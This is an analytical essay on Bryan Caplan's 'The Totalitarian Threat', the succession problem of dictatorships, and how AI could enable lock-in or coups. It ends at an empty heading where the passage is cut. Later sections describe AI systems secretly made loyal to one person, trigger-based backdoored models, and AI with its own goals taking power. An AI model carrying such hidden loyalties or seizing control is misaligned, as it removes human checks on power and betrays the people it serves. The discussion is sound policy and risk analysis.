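# Bryan Caplan's "The Totalitarian Threat": stable totalitarianism as a global catastrophic risk

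## Why totalitarian regimes ended and what could have kept them in power

"The Totalitarian Threat" is an essay by Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, about whether a totalitarian government could come to rule the world and stay in power for a thousand years or more. It was published in 2008 as chapter 22 of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Most of the other contributors are natural scientists writing about subjects such as asteroids, nanotechnology and nuclear war.

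Caplan described a draft of the paper in an October 2005 post for Econlib. His "punchline" was that the great technological danger is anything that helps a dictatorship solve the problem of succession, and the great political danger is movement towards world government. Both warnings depend on the claim that the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century could have lasted much longer than they did.

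### Totalitarian and authoritarian

Caplan defines totalitarian regimes by their aim of turning people with ordinary selfish concerns into willing servants of the state. More than 100 million civilians died under these regimes, he writes, and the rulers needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power. The rest served their larger aim. People do not want to change that much, so rulers have to threaten them, and threats on that scale are credible only if rulers carry them out. Some people, such as those born aristocrats, could not comply even if they tried, so the regimes sent them to prison camps or murdered them in large numbers.

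Caplan takes his list of the main features of totalitarian regimes from the historian Richard Pipes: an official ideology that covers everything, a single party under a leader, police terror, party control of the media and the armed forces, and central command of the economy. He argues that each one follows from the aim of remaking human nature. For example, the ideology has to crowd out competing values, and command of the economy makes citizens depend on the state for their living and denies resources to rival centres of power.

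An authoritarian regime is a dictatorship that demands obedience without trying to control the whole of life. Caplan considers it less bad than totalitarianism and far more durable. In *Economist Bryan Caplan thinks education is mostly pointless showing off* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, he said that China no longer counts as totalitarian, and that people have lived under authoritarian rule for most of history without their lives losing meaning. On this view, the Chinese Communist Party's long hold on power doesn't contradict the claim that totalitarianism is short-lived, because the party kept power while its rule became less severe.

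The boundary is blurry. Caplan admits that many people join the party for the perks, and that over time the leadership cares less about remaking people and more about keeping control. A regime in that late, cynical phase can still meet most of Pipes's criteria.

### How the regimes ended

Caplan asks whether the short life of totalitarian regimes was "inherent or accidental". If such regimes tend to collapse on their own, totalitarianism probably isn't a global catastrophic risk. If they fell through bad luck and avoidable mistakes, a later regime could learn from those mistakes. He draws on a passage in George Orwell's novel *1984* that lists four ways a ruling group can lose power: foreign conquest, a revolt of the masses, a strong and discontented middle group, or the rulers' loss of confidence and will to govern. Like Orwell, Caplan treats the rulers' state of mind as the deciding factor.

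Nazi Germany fell to conquest after less than thirteen years. Caplan sees no serious internal opposition to Hitler once he was dictator, and he points out that the generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, so nobody was pushing Hitler to overreach. He concludes that a more cautious Hitler would have ruled for life. Officers did try to kill Hitler in July 1944, but Germany was losing the war by then, which gives Caplan's argument some support. His counterfactual is harder to accept. A Hitler content with Germany's borders would have been a different sort of ruler, because conquest in the east was part of Nazi ideology, and an all-embracing ideology is one of the things that make a regime totalitarian.

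Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and each regime began to soften under the next leader. Nikita Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers and let some of Stalin's critics publish. The colleagues who removed him in 1964 stopped the public discussion of Stalin's crimes but did not bring back the mass killing. As that generation aged, reliable veterans of the Stalin years became hard to find, and in 1985 the party chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev. His moderate liberalisation snowballed, the satellite states broke away in 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Change came faster in China, where Mao died in 1976 and, after a brief power struggle, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised farming and reduced the place of ideology in daily life.

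Caplan rejects as "fundamentally incorrect" the usual explanation that these regimes ended because their systems did not work. Communist rule was most secure when it performed worst, while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan argues that the regimes changed because new leaders would no longer sacrifice lives and wealth to preserve them. The history is good evidence that misery alone does not topple a government whose leader is willing to kill. It is weaker evidence that performance was irrelevant, because a leader can also react to falling behind other countries, and the next step of Caplan's argument depends on that reaction.

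Caplan also thinks the regimes could have tried much harder to keep reformers out of power. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, could have considered only hard-liners in 1985, and Mao could have had Deng killed. This argument relies heavily on hindsight. Khrushchev had been a loyal Stalinist, and Caplan concedes that his turn against Stalinism was perhaps unforeseeable. Mao did purge Deng twice. Everybody acts loyal under terror, so apparent loyalty is a poor guide to what someone will do once in charge.

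### The totalitarian dilemma

From these cases Caplan builds what he calls the totalitarian dilemma.

1. A regime stays totalitarian only while its leaders are committed to it, so its lifespan depends on each new leader being as committed as the last.
2. Officials lose their commitment when they see that people in freer countries are richer and happier. Some of that news reaches everyone, but the party elite sees the outside world first-hand, and the next leader comes from the elite.
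3. A regime can protect its elite by cutting the country off, as North Korea and communist Albania did. Caplan thinks this "hermit" strategy helps for a few generations.
4. A closed country cannot borrow ideas. Totalitarian societies learn and grow slowly to begin with, so a closed one keeps falling behind, until its rivals can remove it at little risk to themselves.

The regime must therefore either accept successors who have doubts or eventually be defeated. But it faces that choice only because free countries exist. If one totalitarian state ruled the earth, its elite would have no direct evidence of a better way to live, and no rival could overtake the state if it stagnated. Stagnation might even help the regime, because "Avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than one that forbids only threatening changes. Caplan thinks ordinary authoritarian governments hardly face this dilemma,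 because many of them deliver tolerable prosperity and seeing life abroad is only mildly demoralising.

A few totalitarian states could be nearly as stable as a single world regime. In *1984*, three such states divide the world and fight a perpetual war. Every country is poor and miserable, so people aren't disillusioned by comparing their own with the others, and the external enemy keeps up ideological fervour. Each state only has to keep pace with other stagnant states. If one falls so far behind that a neighbour can easily conquer it, the world moves closer to a single regime. Caplan thinks the main threat to this arrangement is secession, because the more independent countries there are, the more likely it is that one will liberalise and make the others look bad.

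Caplan grants that he has very few observations to support this, and that the collapse of the Soviet bloc was so interconnected that it "basically counts as only one data point". The collapse also has rival explanations. The sociologist Randall Collins published a structural one before it happened, in a 1986 essay. He argued that geography and resources decide whether empires grow or shrink. The Soviet Union had enemies on several sides, a smaller economy than the alliance against it, and an empire that was expensive to hold. In his account, such military burdens strain a state's finances, the elite divides over how to relieve the strain, and the state breaks down. A Politburo of hard-liners would have faced the same financial strain as Gorbachev.

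Caplan and Collins disagree about how much Gorbachev's appointment in 1985 mattered. Their disagreement matters less for the dilemma than it seems, because Collins also describes pressure from outside, and a state without rivals can't lose an arms race. Explanations that blame internal faults, such as planners who lack information or officials who steal, would weaken Caplan's argument more, since a world regime would have the same faults. Caplan would presumably reply that Stalin's and Mao's governments survived far worse things than inefficiency.

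A more awkward problem for the second step is that comparison with the West explains the reforms of Gorbachev's generation well but the changes of 1953 badly. Caplan himself told Wiblin and Harris that policy changed radically within weeks of Stalin's death, in ways that people would have been shot for suggesting while he lived. Soviet leaders did not first learn in those weeks that Americans were richer. They may have had a simpler motive, since the terror had killed many senior communists and Stalin's heirs wanted to live. That motive doesn't depend on foreign countries, so if it is strong, a world regime might also soften at its first change of leader, and the disappearance of free countries would prolong its rule less than Caplan supposes.

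### Technologies that could settle succession

Caplan thinks better surveillance, such as Orwell's "telescreens" that monitor their viewers, would add little to a totalitarian regime's lifespan. Totalitarian states were extremely stable without telescreens as long as their leaders remained believers, and after Stalin the Soviet government kept a nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The danger to the regime is the closet sceptic inside the party, whom surveillance would not reveal because he says and does all the right things.

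By 2018 Caplan was a little more worried. When Wiblin and Harris raised China's social credit system, which would rate citizens partly on loyalty, he guessed that such a tool was about 25% worse than what totalitarian regimes already do. He also accepted that cheap mass surveillance could make a government more stable if the government backs it with threats.

The technologies Caplan fears more all affect who becomes leader or whether a new leader is needed. Brain scans could expose doubters and keep them out of the party. Psychiatric drugs could make people docile without making them much less productive. Genetic tests could identify likely doubters before they have formed any opinions. Caplan cites evidence that political orientation has a significant genetic component, and imagines a regime that bars anyone with a predisposition to critical thinking from the party. A more ambitious government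 could sterilise or murder people with that predisposition, use selective abortion, or breed its citizens in test tubes and raise them in state orphanages. Life extension would instead make succession rare, because the dictator would not age.

Some of these methods are weaker than they look. A scan at the time of appointment shows what a candidate believes that day, but a leader can change his mind in office, when nobody has the authority to scan him. Caplan himself says that Gorbachev's full intentions are still unclear. Drugs also leave the top leader uncontrolled, because somebody undrugged has to give the orders. A tendency can be heritable across a population without there being a genetic test that identifies one future reformer. Caplan does not consider artificial intelligence as an answer to succession, though later writers do.

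Caplan considers the objection that technology has so far weakened totalitarian regimes. Fax machines and photocopiers, for example, helped people behind the Iron Curtain learn about the outside world and organise. He answers that technology's past effects are a poor guide to its future ones, and that it will probably eventually provide what those regimes lacked to stay in power. He adds that the result could be less violent than the old regimes, because a population bred or drugged into docility would want to do what its government asked, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

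### What happens when dictators die

The political scientists Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, found that a dictator's death in office, unlike most other changes of leader, rarely opens the way to a change of regime. This is surprising if succession is the weak point of totalitarian regimes. Their main figures, given in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, come from data on all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012.

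| | After a death in office | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the same year | 6% | 32% |

Part of the gap comes from selection. Coups and revolts happen because a regime is already in trouble, but a leader can die of natural causes while his regime is stable. The men around him have then supported him to the end, and they keep their privileges by agreeing quickly on a replacement. Institutions also help a regime survive its leader's death. When the leader died, 22% of highly personalised dictatorships collapsed, compared with 6% of those with a strong party or a comparable structure.

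These numbers are weaker evidence against Caplan than they appear, because they measure whether a regime survives, and his argument is about whether its severity survives. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz's data set of 280 autocratic regimes, treats a regime as persisting when someone from the incumbent leadership group takes over. It correctly counts the Soviet regime as surviving Stalin's death, but the killing declined and the camps emptied afterward.

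The evidence on whether repression eases after a leader's exit is thinner, but it supports Caplan. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) studied 123 authoritarian regimes between 1992 and 2019, excluding monarchies. After the exit of a leader who had ruled for twenty years or more, the same regime was still in place a year later in 45% of cases, a new autocracy had replaced it in 31%, and democracy followed in 24%. Yet repression tended to ease within five years of a leader's exit, especially after long-ruling leaders who had concentrated power in their own hands. They suspect that repression was returning to its normal level, because it usually rises towards the end of a long reign. They also note that Soviet repression fell under Khrushchev, rose under Brezhnev and fell again under Gorbachev. Few of the regimes in their sample were totalitarian in Pipes's sense, so the finding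 applies only loosely to Caplan's cases.

Still, it suggests how hard it would be to keep totalitarianism stable. Suppose each leader of a world regime rules for 25 years, so that there are about forty successions in a thousand years. For an even chance that the regime stays as severe through all of them, each handover needs about a 98% chance of success. At 76%, the rate at which ordinary regimes last five years past a leader's death, the chance of forty successes in a row is below one in 50,000. This calculation assumes that the handovers are independent, and the 76% comes from a world with free countries and without brain scans, conditions that Caplan fears could change.

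### A dictator who does not age

Life extension would avoid the forty handovers. In *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described how he tried to estimate the difference this would make. He fitted a Cox proportional hazards model to a database of political leaders, which estimates how factors such as age affect a current ruler's chance of losing power in the next period. For authoritarian leaders, the risk starts high, drops as they get rid of their competitors, and later rises slowly, partly because of ageing. Removing the effect of age increased their estimated time in power by an average of four years, from a typical twelve or so. Sandberg said that most dictators are brought down by the frightening people they surround themselves with.

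Stalin had a programme to make himself immortal. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris, Caplan put the probability that Stalin would still be ruling the Soviet Union if it had worked at 80%. When he was then told of Sandberg's result, he said that much depends on how far one believes in "great man" theories of history rather than the structural theories that many social scientists prefer. He said he knew too much Soviet history to think that Stalin was replaceable. He also saw no pattern of insiders toppling the leaders of hardcore totalitarian regimes. Of the regimes he had mentioned, only Pol Pot's ended before its leader died, and that was because Vietnam invaded Cambodia, which had no nuclear weapons.

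An 80% chance of lasting from 1953 to 2018 implies a risk of losing power of about 0.3% a year, if the risk is constant. An average reign of sixteen years, Sandberg's figure without ageing, implies about 6%. But the two estimates describe different people. Sandberg's average includes new strongmen who last only eighteen months, whereas Stalin had survived that phase decades before he died. Milan Svolik, a political scientist cited by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, finds that the longer a dictator has been in office, the less likely his inner circle is to remove him. In Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's own data, death is the most common reason that leaders with twenty years or more in power leave office. It accounts for 31% of their exits, and for 50% among those who are also personalist rulers aged 65 or over. Life extension would keep these leaders in place, and an average over all dictators barely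 reflects them.

So Caplan is probably right that Sandberg's figure of four years is too low for a ruler like Stalin. But Caplan's own figure also has a limit, because at a 0.3% annual risk of losing power, even a Stalin who never aged would have only about a 3% chance of ruling for a thousand years.

### North Korea

North Korea has come closest to solving the problem of succession without any of Caplan's technologies. Kim Il-sung died in 1994 and Kim Jong-il in 2011, and each time a son took over and kept the regime largely as severe as before. Caplan told Wiblin and Harris that on the night of the second death he thought anything could happen, including a purge or the murder of the heir, Kim Jong-un. After Kim had his uncle executed, Caplan concluded that the new leader was in control. In a 2022 interview, Caplan put the probability that Kim will rule until he dies at 80%, and said that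 the regime had come close to perfecting "the engineering design of tyranny".

North Korea may be preparing for a third handover of power. South Korea's intelligence service considers Kim's teenage daughter his likely heir, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea trying to learn if Kim Jong-un has a son* (2026). In December the service added that Kim also seems to have a younger child, and that an older son, if there is one, is not in line to succeed him, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean leader believed to have child younger than his known daughter* (2026).

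North Korea's record is hard to square with the claim that successors lose their commitment to totalitarianism when they can compare their country with richer, freer ones. Kim Jong-un, by most accounts, went to school in Switzerland and still went home to run a poor, closed country. This may be because his rule is hereditary. A Kim who liberalises puts his family's property and perhaps his life at risk, whereas a career official can hope to keep his position under a milder system. The country also isn't completely sealed off. South Korea's intelligence service estimates that North Korea has sent around 200,000 workers to China and Russia, according to The Korea Times.

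The other half of the dilemma looks even weaker. Caplan wrote in 2008 that a hermit state's neighbours would overwhelm it in the long run. North Korea is very far behind South Korea, but because it has nuclear weapons, its regime can no longer be removed at little risk. Caplan made the same point about Stalin in 2018, and in 2022 he said that the arsenal might make the North Korean dictatorship nearly immortal. If so, a single country can stay totalitarian for a very long time beside free ones, and the absence of a free world matters less than Caplan argued in the chapter. Albania, the other hermit state he names, had no nuclear weapons, and its dictator, Enver Hoxha, had no political heir in his family. Hoxha died in 1985, and communist rule in Albania ended within seven years, as part of its collapse across the bloc.

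## How AI changes the argument

Caplan mentions AI only once in his chapter for Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), in a footnote about world government. Bostrom had suggested in a 2006 paper that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let the country that made it subjugate all the others. Caplan replied that modern communications make it "highly implausible" that a first mover could keep its monopoly long enough to realign world politics.

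Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, who wrote the chapter on nanotechnology just before Caplan's, were more worried than he was. They ranked "domination by nano-enabled governments" and global war as the technology's two worst risks, and saw a high probability of at least one occurring this century. They also thought factories that build products molecule by molecule might exist before 2020. Nobody has built one, so AI is now the better test of Caplan's reply.

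### How long a first mover could stay ahead

Caplan is right that knowledge of AI spreads quickly. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and trail the strongest American models by some months. Rivals can read published research and hire each other's staff. They can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation.

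Hardware spreads less easily than ideas, though. Training the strongest models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, and the United States restricts China's access to them. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, and the leading laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar predict in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that companies will probably keep their most powerful capabilities, such as military research and advanced hacking, from the public for a long time. If they do, a rival might not know how far behind it is.

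The value of a lead depends on what the leader can do before rivals catch up. Shulman (2011), then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, compared AI with the atomic bomb. The United States tested its first bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in 1949, with a lot of help from spies. Keeping the American monopoly would have required a great deal of money and loss of life. Shulman argued that a similar gap in AI could let the leader secure a monopoly with much less of both, if AI had by then greatly accelerated research. If AI made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would be worth five years of research at the old pace, longer than the American lead in nuclear weapons.

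AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. But if research went ten times faster, weapons would not be produced ten times faster, because factories and field tests take time. A rival with a nuclear arsenal could also still deter an attack. As long as leads last only months and progress continues at roughly its present pace, Caplan is probably right that no country could use AI to subjugate the rest. His reply would fail if research accelerated sharply in one place before others caught up, which good communications would do little to prevent.

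### How AI could settle succession

The footnote treats AI only as a way to win power. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is about keeping power. They cite Caplan's chapter for two of the reasons past governments did not last, comparison with freer countries and the succession problem, and argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove both. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and their argument doesn't require superintelligence.

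Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a feature of the future locked in at a certain time if many outcomes were possible before that time and far fewer have any real chance afterwards. Toby Ord had written in *The Precipice* (2020) that lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Ord's definition depends on who counts as able to make a change, which is hard to say about AI systems designed not to want one.

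Their argument begins with how a founder could record what he wants. A book of doctrine leaves gaps. The Bible's writers, for example, can't answer questions about technologies they never saw. A founder with AGI could instead leave behind a mind, either an AI system that had spent a long time learning how he would judge difficult cases or, if the technology arrives, a digital copy of his brain. Whenever a new question came up, the regime could start a fresh copy of that mind and ask it.

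Digital storage can also make accidental errors extremely rare. The simplest method is to keep several copies and use the majority value for each bit. If each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority of three copies is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. The error rate falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. The same method works for calculations. To keep the overall risk of error constant, a computation of *w* steps needs total work proportional to *w* log *w*, which is feasible even when *w* is huge. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the regime would also spread its copies around the world.

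But even a perfectly stored goal could change as the system learned. An AI system that governs has to keep learning about the world, and learning sometimes changes values, at least in people. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several precautions. The regime could often reset its AI systems to a version it had already tested. For important decisions, it could consult many fresh copies, give each the facts in a different order, and see whether they agree. It could have copies that had learned little supervise those that had learned a lot. It could also run a copy through simulated crises in which betrayal would seem advantageous.

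A regime could test its AI officials every day. This would go further than the brain scans that Caplan feared, which could miss a leader's later change of mind.

Enforcement would no longer need human supporters either. Rebellions often succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside, and AI systems that shared the regime's goals would do neither. They could also watch everyone. In 2022, computers with roughly the processing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year for each person under constant watch, which no government could afford for its whole population. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, so another decade at those rates would reduce the cost to between about $300 and $15,000 per person a year.

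A dominant regime probably wouldn't need to watch people so closely. If AI systems did all its essential work, a strike or boycott could not bring it down. The regime would mainly have to stop people from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or leaving for parts of space beyond its reach.

### Where the method could fail

None of this works unless the regime's engineers can make AI systems reliably pursue the goals they choose. This is known as the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a regime without rivals would need to solve only an easy version of it. Human-level systems would be enough, and the regime could spend years examining them and accept that they were slow and expensive to run. If people deploy AGI widely without solving alignment, they expect AI systems with goals of their own to end up in charge.

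The argument also assumes that the regime already has uncontested military and economic dominance. This matters most for the precautions against changing goals. AI officials that keep learning may drift from the founder's goals, so in the extreme case the regime would ban any research or philosophy that might unsettle them, and perhaps stop technological progress altogether. A regime with rivals would fall behind them if it did this, as it would under the hermit strategy.

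AI would make the totalitarian dilemma milder but would not end it while other powers exist. Visiting a richer country wouldn't demoralise an AI official that had never wanted to be rich. AIs doing research could also help a closed country keep inventing things without foreign ideas. But the country would still need advanced chips, which very few places can make.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit they can't rule out every source of drift, and they are unsure whether a single cyberattack could bring down a very centralised system. They claim that lock-in is feasible, but mostly leave aside how likely it is. They are especially confident that a regime on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating.

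Some parts of their argument are better supported than others. Error correction is proven engineering, but the claim that an AI system's goals could stay stable for centuries is a prediction about machines that nobody has run for even a decade. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weakest points in his own case that this century may be the most important in history. He described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report backed it. *AGI and Lock-in* fills in much of the missing reasoning, but it had no long-term observations of such systems to draw on.

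### Taking power without supporters

A regime has to gain power before it can make its rule last. Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists "robust totalitarianism" first among four catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Dafoe thought that lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere could shift power from the public to leaders, and that even democracies could slide into totalitarianism. The idea parallels Caplan's, but it isn't clear that Dafoe drew on him. Dafoe gives no source for it in that passage, though for a different risk he cites another chapter of the book that contains Caplan's.

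Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe in detail how a person or a small group could use AI to take over a country. They cite *AGI and Lock-in* but not Caplan, so their work is also parallel to his. They write that even dictators rely on other people to fight, administer and produce, and that those people can refuse. They describe three ways AI could end that reliance.

One way AI could enable a coup is if AI systems are made openly loyal to whoever leads an institution. For example, a country might buy robot soldiers during a crisis. The president insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, and the makers train them to follow both the law and the president without settling which comes first. When he later gives an illegal order, some of them obey. He might not need many, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

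AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Those systems would build the same loyalty into their successors, and eventually the armed forces would buy equipment that such systems had designed. Researchers have already trained models that behave normally until a particular trigger appears. Secretly doing this to a major commercial model would be very difficult today, because it takes a lot of technical work and colleagues would probably notice, but if AI did the development, there might be no human colleagues to notice.

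The remaining way is exclusive access, in which a few people have much better AI than anyone else. They could use it to design weapons, hack into the army's robots or plan a political takeover. Exclusive access could work even in a country that had not automated its army at all. It would also make a secret loyalty easier to hide, because auditors with weaker AI might not be able to find it.

All three scenarios depend on AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025. The first two also require governments and armies to give AI systems a great deal of authority. Officers have good reasons to be careful about doing so, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that military competition would push them to hurry. This is plausible, since officers who fear losing a war soon will worry less about a coup years later.

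An AI-enabled coup needs neither the mass movement nor the radical ideology that brought Caplan's totalitarians to power, so someone watching for a new communist or fascist party could miss it. Established democracies would be at risk too. They rarely suffer military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same, but AI systems could replace those soldiers. Once in power, the new ruler could also replace his closest allies with AI, and Sandberg said such allies bring down most dictators. If AI had made the country dominant over all others, he might effectively control the world. Caplan's reply to Bostrom doesn't cover this case because it concerns one country's monopoly against others, not a struggle within the leading country.

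A ruler whose AI systems farm, fight and govern might not be totalitarian in Caplan's sense, because he would have no need to remake people and could leave them alone. He would also lose little by letting them starve, since he would need nothing from them.

Loyal machines would not settle succession by themselves either. If they obey one man, somebody has to decide whom they obey when he dies. He could name an heir, but that brings back the old risk that the heir believes in something else. To avoid it, he would have to live indefinitely or bind the machines to a fixed set of goals, as in *AGI and Lock-in*. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that coup leaders could stay in power indefinitely by fixing the machines' goals.

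### Would AI really protect rulers?

A ruler who replaces soldiers with AI systems has to trust whoever built them. Most autocrats have no leading AI company at home and would have to buy from abroad. Human plotters must recruit officers one at a time and may approach one who is loyal to the ruler, but a hidden loyalty built into the AI systems, or a security flaw they share, could turn a whole robot army against him at once. A sensible dictator might keep human guards or buy from several suppliers. Either choice would restore some of the dependence on other people that AI was supposed to end.

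This is a good reason to doubt that AI would make every present dictator secure, but a weaker reason to expect freedom, because a plotter who takes over the robots becomes the next dictator. It also hardly applies to a ruler who controls the leading AI laboratory himself.

Wide access to AI would be a better protection. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar agree that a small group would still struggle to take over a country if everyone had similar capabilities, since different groups could keep each other in check. They recommend that companies share even dangerous capabilities with several independent bodies, and that armies buy AI from more than one provider. They conclude that such measures could make the risk very low, which is optimistic because a leader who wants power will try to remove these safeguards. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, which is mainly about the dangers, the economist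 Carvalho (2025) accepts that AI could bring abundance and "unprecedented human freedom", but abundance would not determine who commands the army.

AI could also help totalitarian rulers get accurate information. Caplan writes that their subordinates are afraid to report bad news, and he gives the example of Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. An AI adviser need not fear punishment, so it could report what they would withhold. But if its developers train it to please the ruler, it may be as likely as a frightened official to tell him what he wants to hear.

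### Caplan's own view of AI

Caplan is not very worried about AI. In an interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, recorded in late 2023, he said he thought the risk of a very bad outcome was very low. Until about a year earlier, he had considered AI "total vaporware". He had given GPT-3 his labour economics midterm, and it got a D. GPT-4 then got As on the same exams, and he changed his mind about what the technology could do. Wiblin characterised Caplan's remaining scepticism as a common-sense expectation that the future won't be radically different from the past, and that AI will be like electricity or the steam engine.

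Much of the debate about AI risk concerns machines that act against everyone. A reader of Econlib (2016), for instance, asked Caplan whether a strong AI would be like a new human species that might wipe out the old one, as happened to the Neanderthals. Wiblin set that kind of risk aside in the interview, saying that people should be nervous even if AI never exceeds human intelligence or has an agenda of its own.

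The more confident someone is that AI will stay obedient, the more they should care about who controls it. A common reason for calm about AI is that machines have no ambitions and serve whoever programs them, so any danger comes from people. This may be a fair answer to the reader's worry about a new species, but it doesn't answer the fear of AI-backed dictators, because a dictator needs an army that does exactly what its programmer wants, like the one Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. Machines with their own goals would be less useful to him, since they might help him seize power but could then take it from him.

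In 2008, Caplan recommended "freedom for individuals combined with heavy scrutiny for government" for brain research and genetic engineering. Applied to AI, this policy would subject a president with robot soldiers to heavy scrutiny. It is poorly suited to the head of an AI company, because he is a private individual and might come to have more power than the government that is supposed to keep him in check.

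The comparison with electricity and steam engines also fails here, because AI could be the first technology that lets a ruler govern without the help of millions of people. Electricity and steam engines made governments much stronger, but rulers still needed people to run the machines, and the people they needed included the party officials who lost faith in communism.

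## World government and fear of catastrophe as routes to tyranny

In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Caplan predicts that countries will move towards world government democratically, not through conquest, if they do so at all. He worries that such a government could later become totalitarian, and that fear of disaster might persuade people to create one.

### From a treaty to a world state

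In 2008 Caplan thought world government was unlikely in the near future because countries had recently tended to break up, but he expected it to emerge gradually over a few centuries. His main evidence was the European Union, whose members had come perhaps half-way to a regional government without conquest. He thought that if Europe traded freely within its borders but kept out foreign goods, countries elsewhere might form trading blocs of their own, which could grow into political unions, as the European Economic Community did. The rival unions might eventually merge. Caplan points out that the European Union would have sounded as improbable in 1945 as a union of North and South America within a century sounds now.

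A shared danger could speed the move towards world government. In Caplan's environmental example, governments begin with treaties on single problems, such as the Kyoto treaty on greenhouse gases. Environmentalists reply that there are many more problems, and solving them one at a time with everybody's consent starts to look hopeless. Governments then sign one broad treaty committing them to a common environmental policy, use economic and other pressure to bring in the countries that refuse, and set up a "Global Environmental Protection Agency" to carry out the policy. Since environmental rules affect so much of the economy, an agency strong enough to do its job would end up running a great deal of its members' domestic policy, and political union would become much more likely. Caplan sees "at least a modest probability" that the new world government would decay into totalitarianism, and then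 no free country would remain outside to demoralise its elite or overtake it.

Environmental politics has not gone this way since 2008. The 2015 Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own emissions target and has no penalty for missing it. The United States has left it twice, and Britain has left the European Union. None of this refutes a forecast about centuries, but it suggests that governments resist the crucial step of giving an outside agency power over domestic policy. European governments did take that step, but with neighbouring democracies and while keeping the right to leave.

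The journalist Robert Wright welcomes the trend toward world government that Caplan fears. In *Nonzero* (2000), which Caplan quotes at length, Wright observes that an invasion from space would make the idea respectable overnight. He thinks that terrorism, international crime, environmental damage and epidemics will gradually have the same effect. The sacrifice seems small to him, and he asks whether people would rather lose control of their freezers, which international inspectors might search for anthrax, or lose their lives in a biological attack.

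Caplan calls this "best-case thinking", because a world government might do major harm for minor gains. But Wright's inspectors have one narrow power, which they use only when evidence points to someone. Caplan's objection works only if such powers tend to grow. His environmental example illustrates that tendency but does not prove it.

### Movements that ask for great sacrifices

Caplan also counts radical ideologies as a risk factor. He writes that before they take power, all totalitarians believe the existing order is terribly wrong and they must change it by any means necessary. For communists, the great evil was private ownership of the means of production. For Nazis, it was the supposed decline of the Aryan race, and for totalitarian religious movements, it is secularisation and pluralism. Caplan infers that the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement believes in a grave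 danger that only great sacrifices can avert. For example, a movement convinced that the environment is close to collapse might use that fear to justify what he calls "Green totalitarianism".

This inference is based on what the movements that became totalitarian had in common. Many others have asked for great sacrifices without ending in tyranny. Britain and the United States conscripted soldiers and rationed food during the Second World War, then gave up most of those powers. A call for sacrifice is therefore a weak warning sign by itself. It is more worrying when the movement also wants to silence its opponents and sets no limit on how long its emergency powers will last.

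Caplan accepts that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. But he thinks that people usually exaggerate such dangers, and that "moderation and inaction are underrated". Countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century often became rich through gradual growth, he writes, while countries that waged "total war" on poverty often starved. This is a good warning about problems that economic growth tends to solve, but growth will not stop somebody from releasing an engineered virus, and it may make the virus easier to build.

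Even people who care only about survival have a reason to fear a totalitarian world state, because such regimes are bad at foreseeing disasters. Subordinates withhold bad news, as Stalin's did, and one leader's quirks can determine what happens to millions of people. In Caplan's view, Hitler ensured his own defeat by declaring war on the United States. But once a totalitarian regime takes a problem seriously, it can mobilise enormous resources. Stalin developed nuclear weapons very quickly by putting them ahead of everything else in the Soviet economy. Caplan adds that when a goal requires radical changes in human behaviour, only totalitarian methods have proved highly effective.

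This weakens the case for centralising power against catastrophes. If countries unite against one known danger and their common government then turns totalitarian, it might deal well with that danger. But it would be worse than its predecessors at noticing the next one, and no independent country would be left to notice it instead. Caplan doubts that this argument will deter people who are already sure which danger matters most. In a 2008 Econlib post, he warned that those who turn to world government for protection "could easily be paving the way for the greater threat of totalitarianism".

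### Would a democratic world government be safer?

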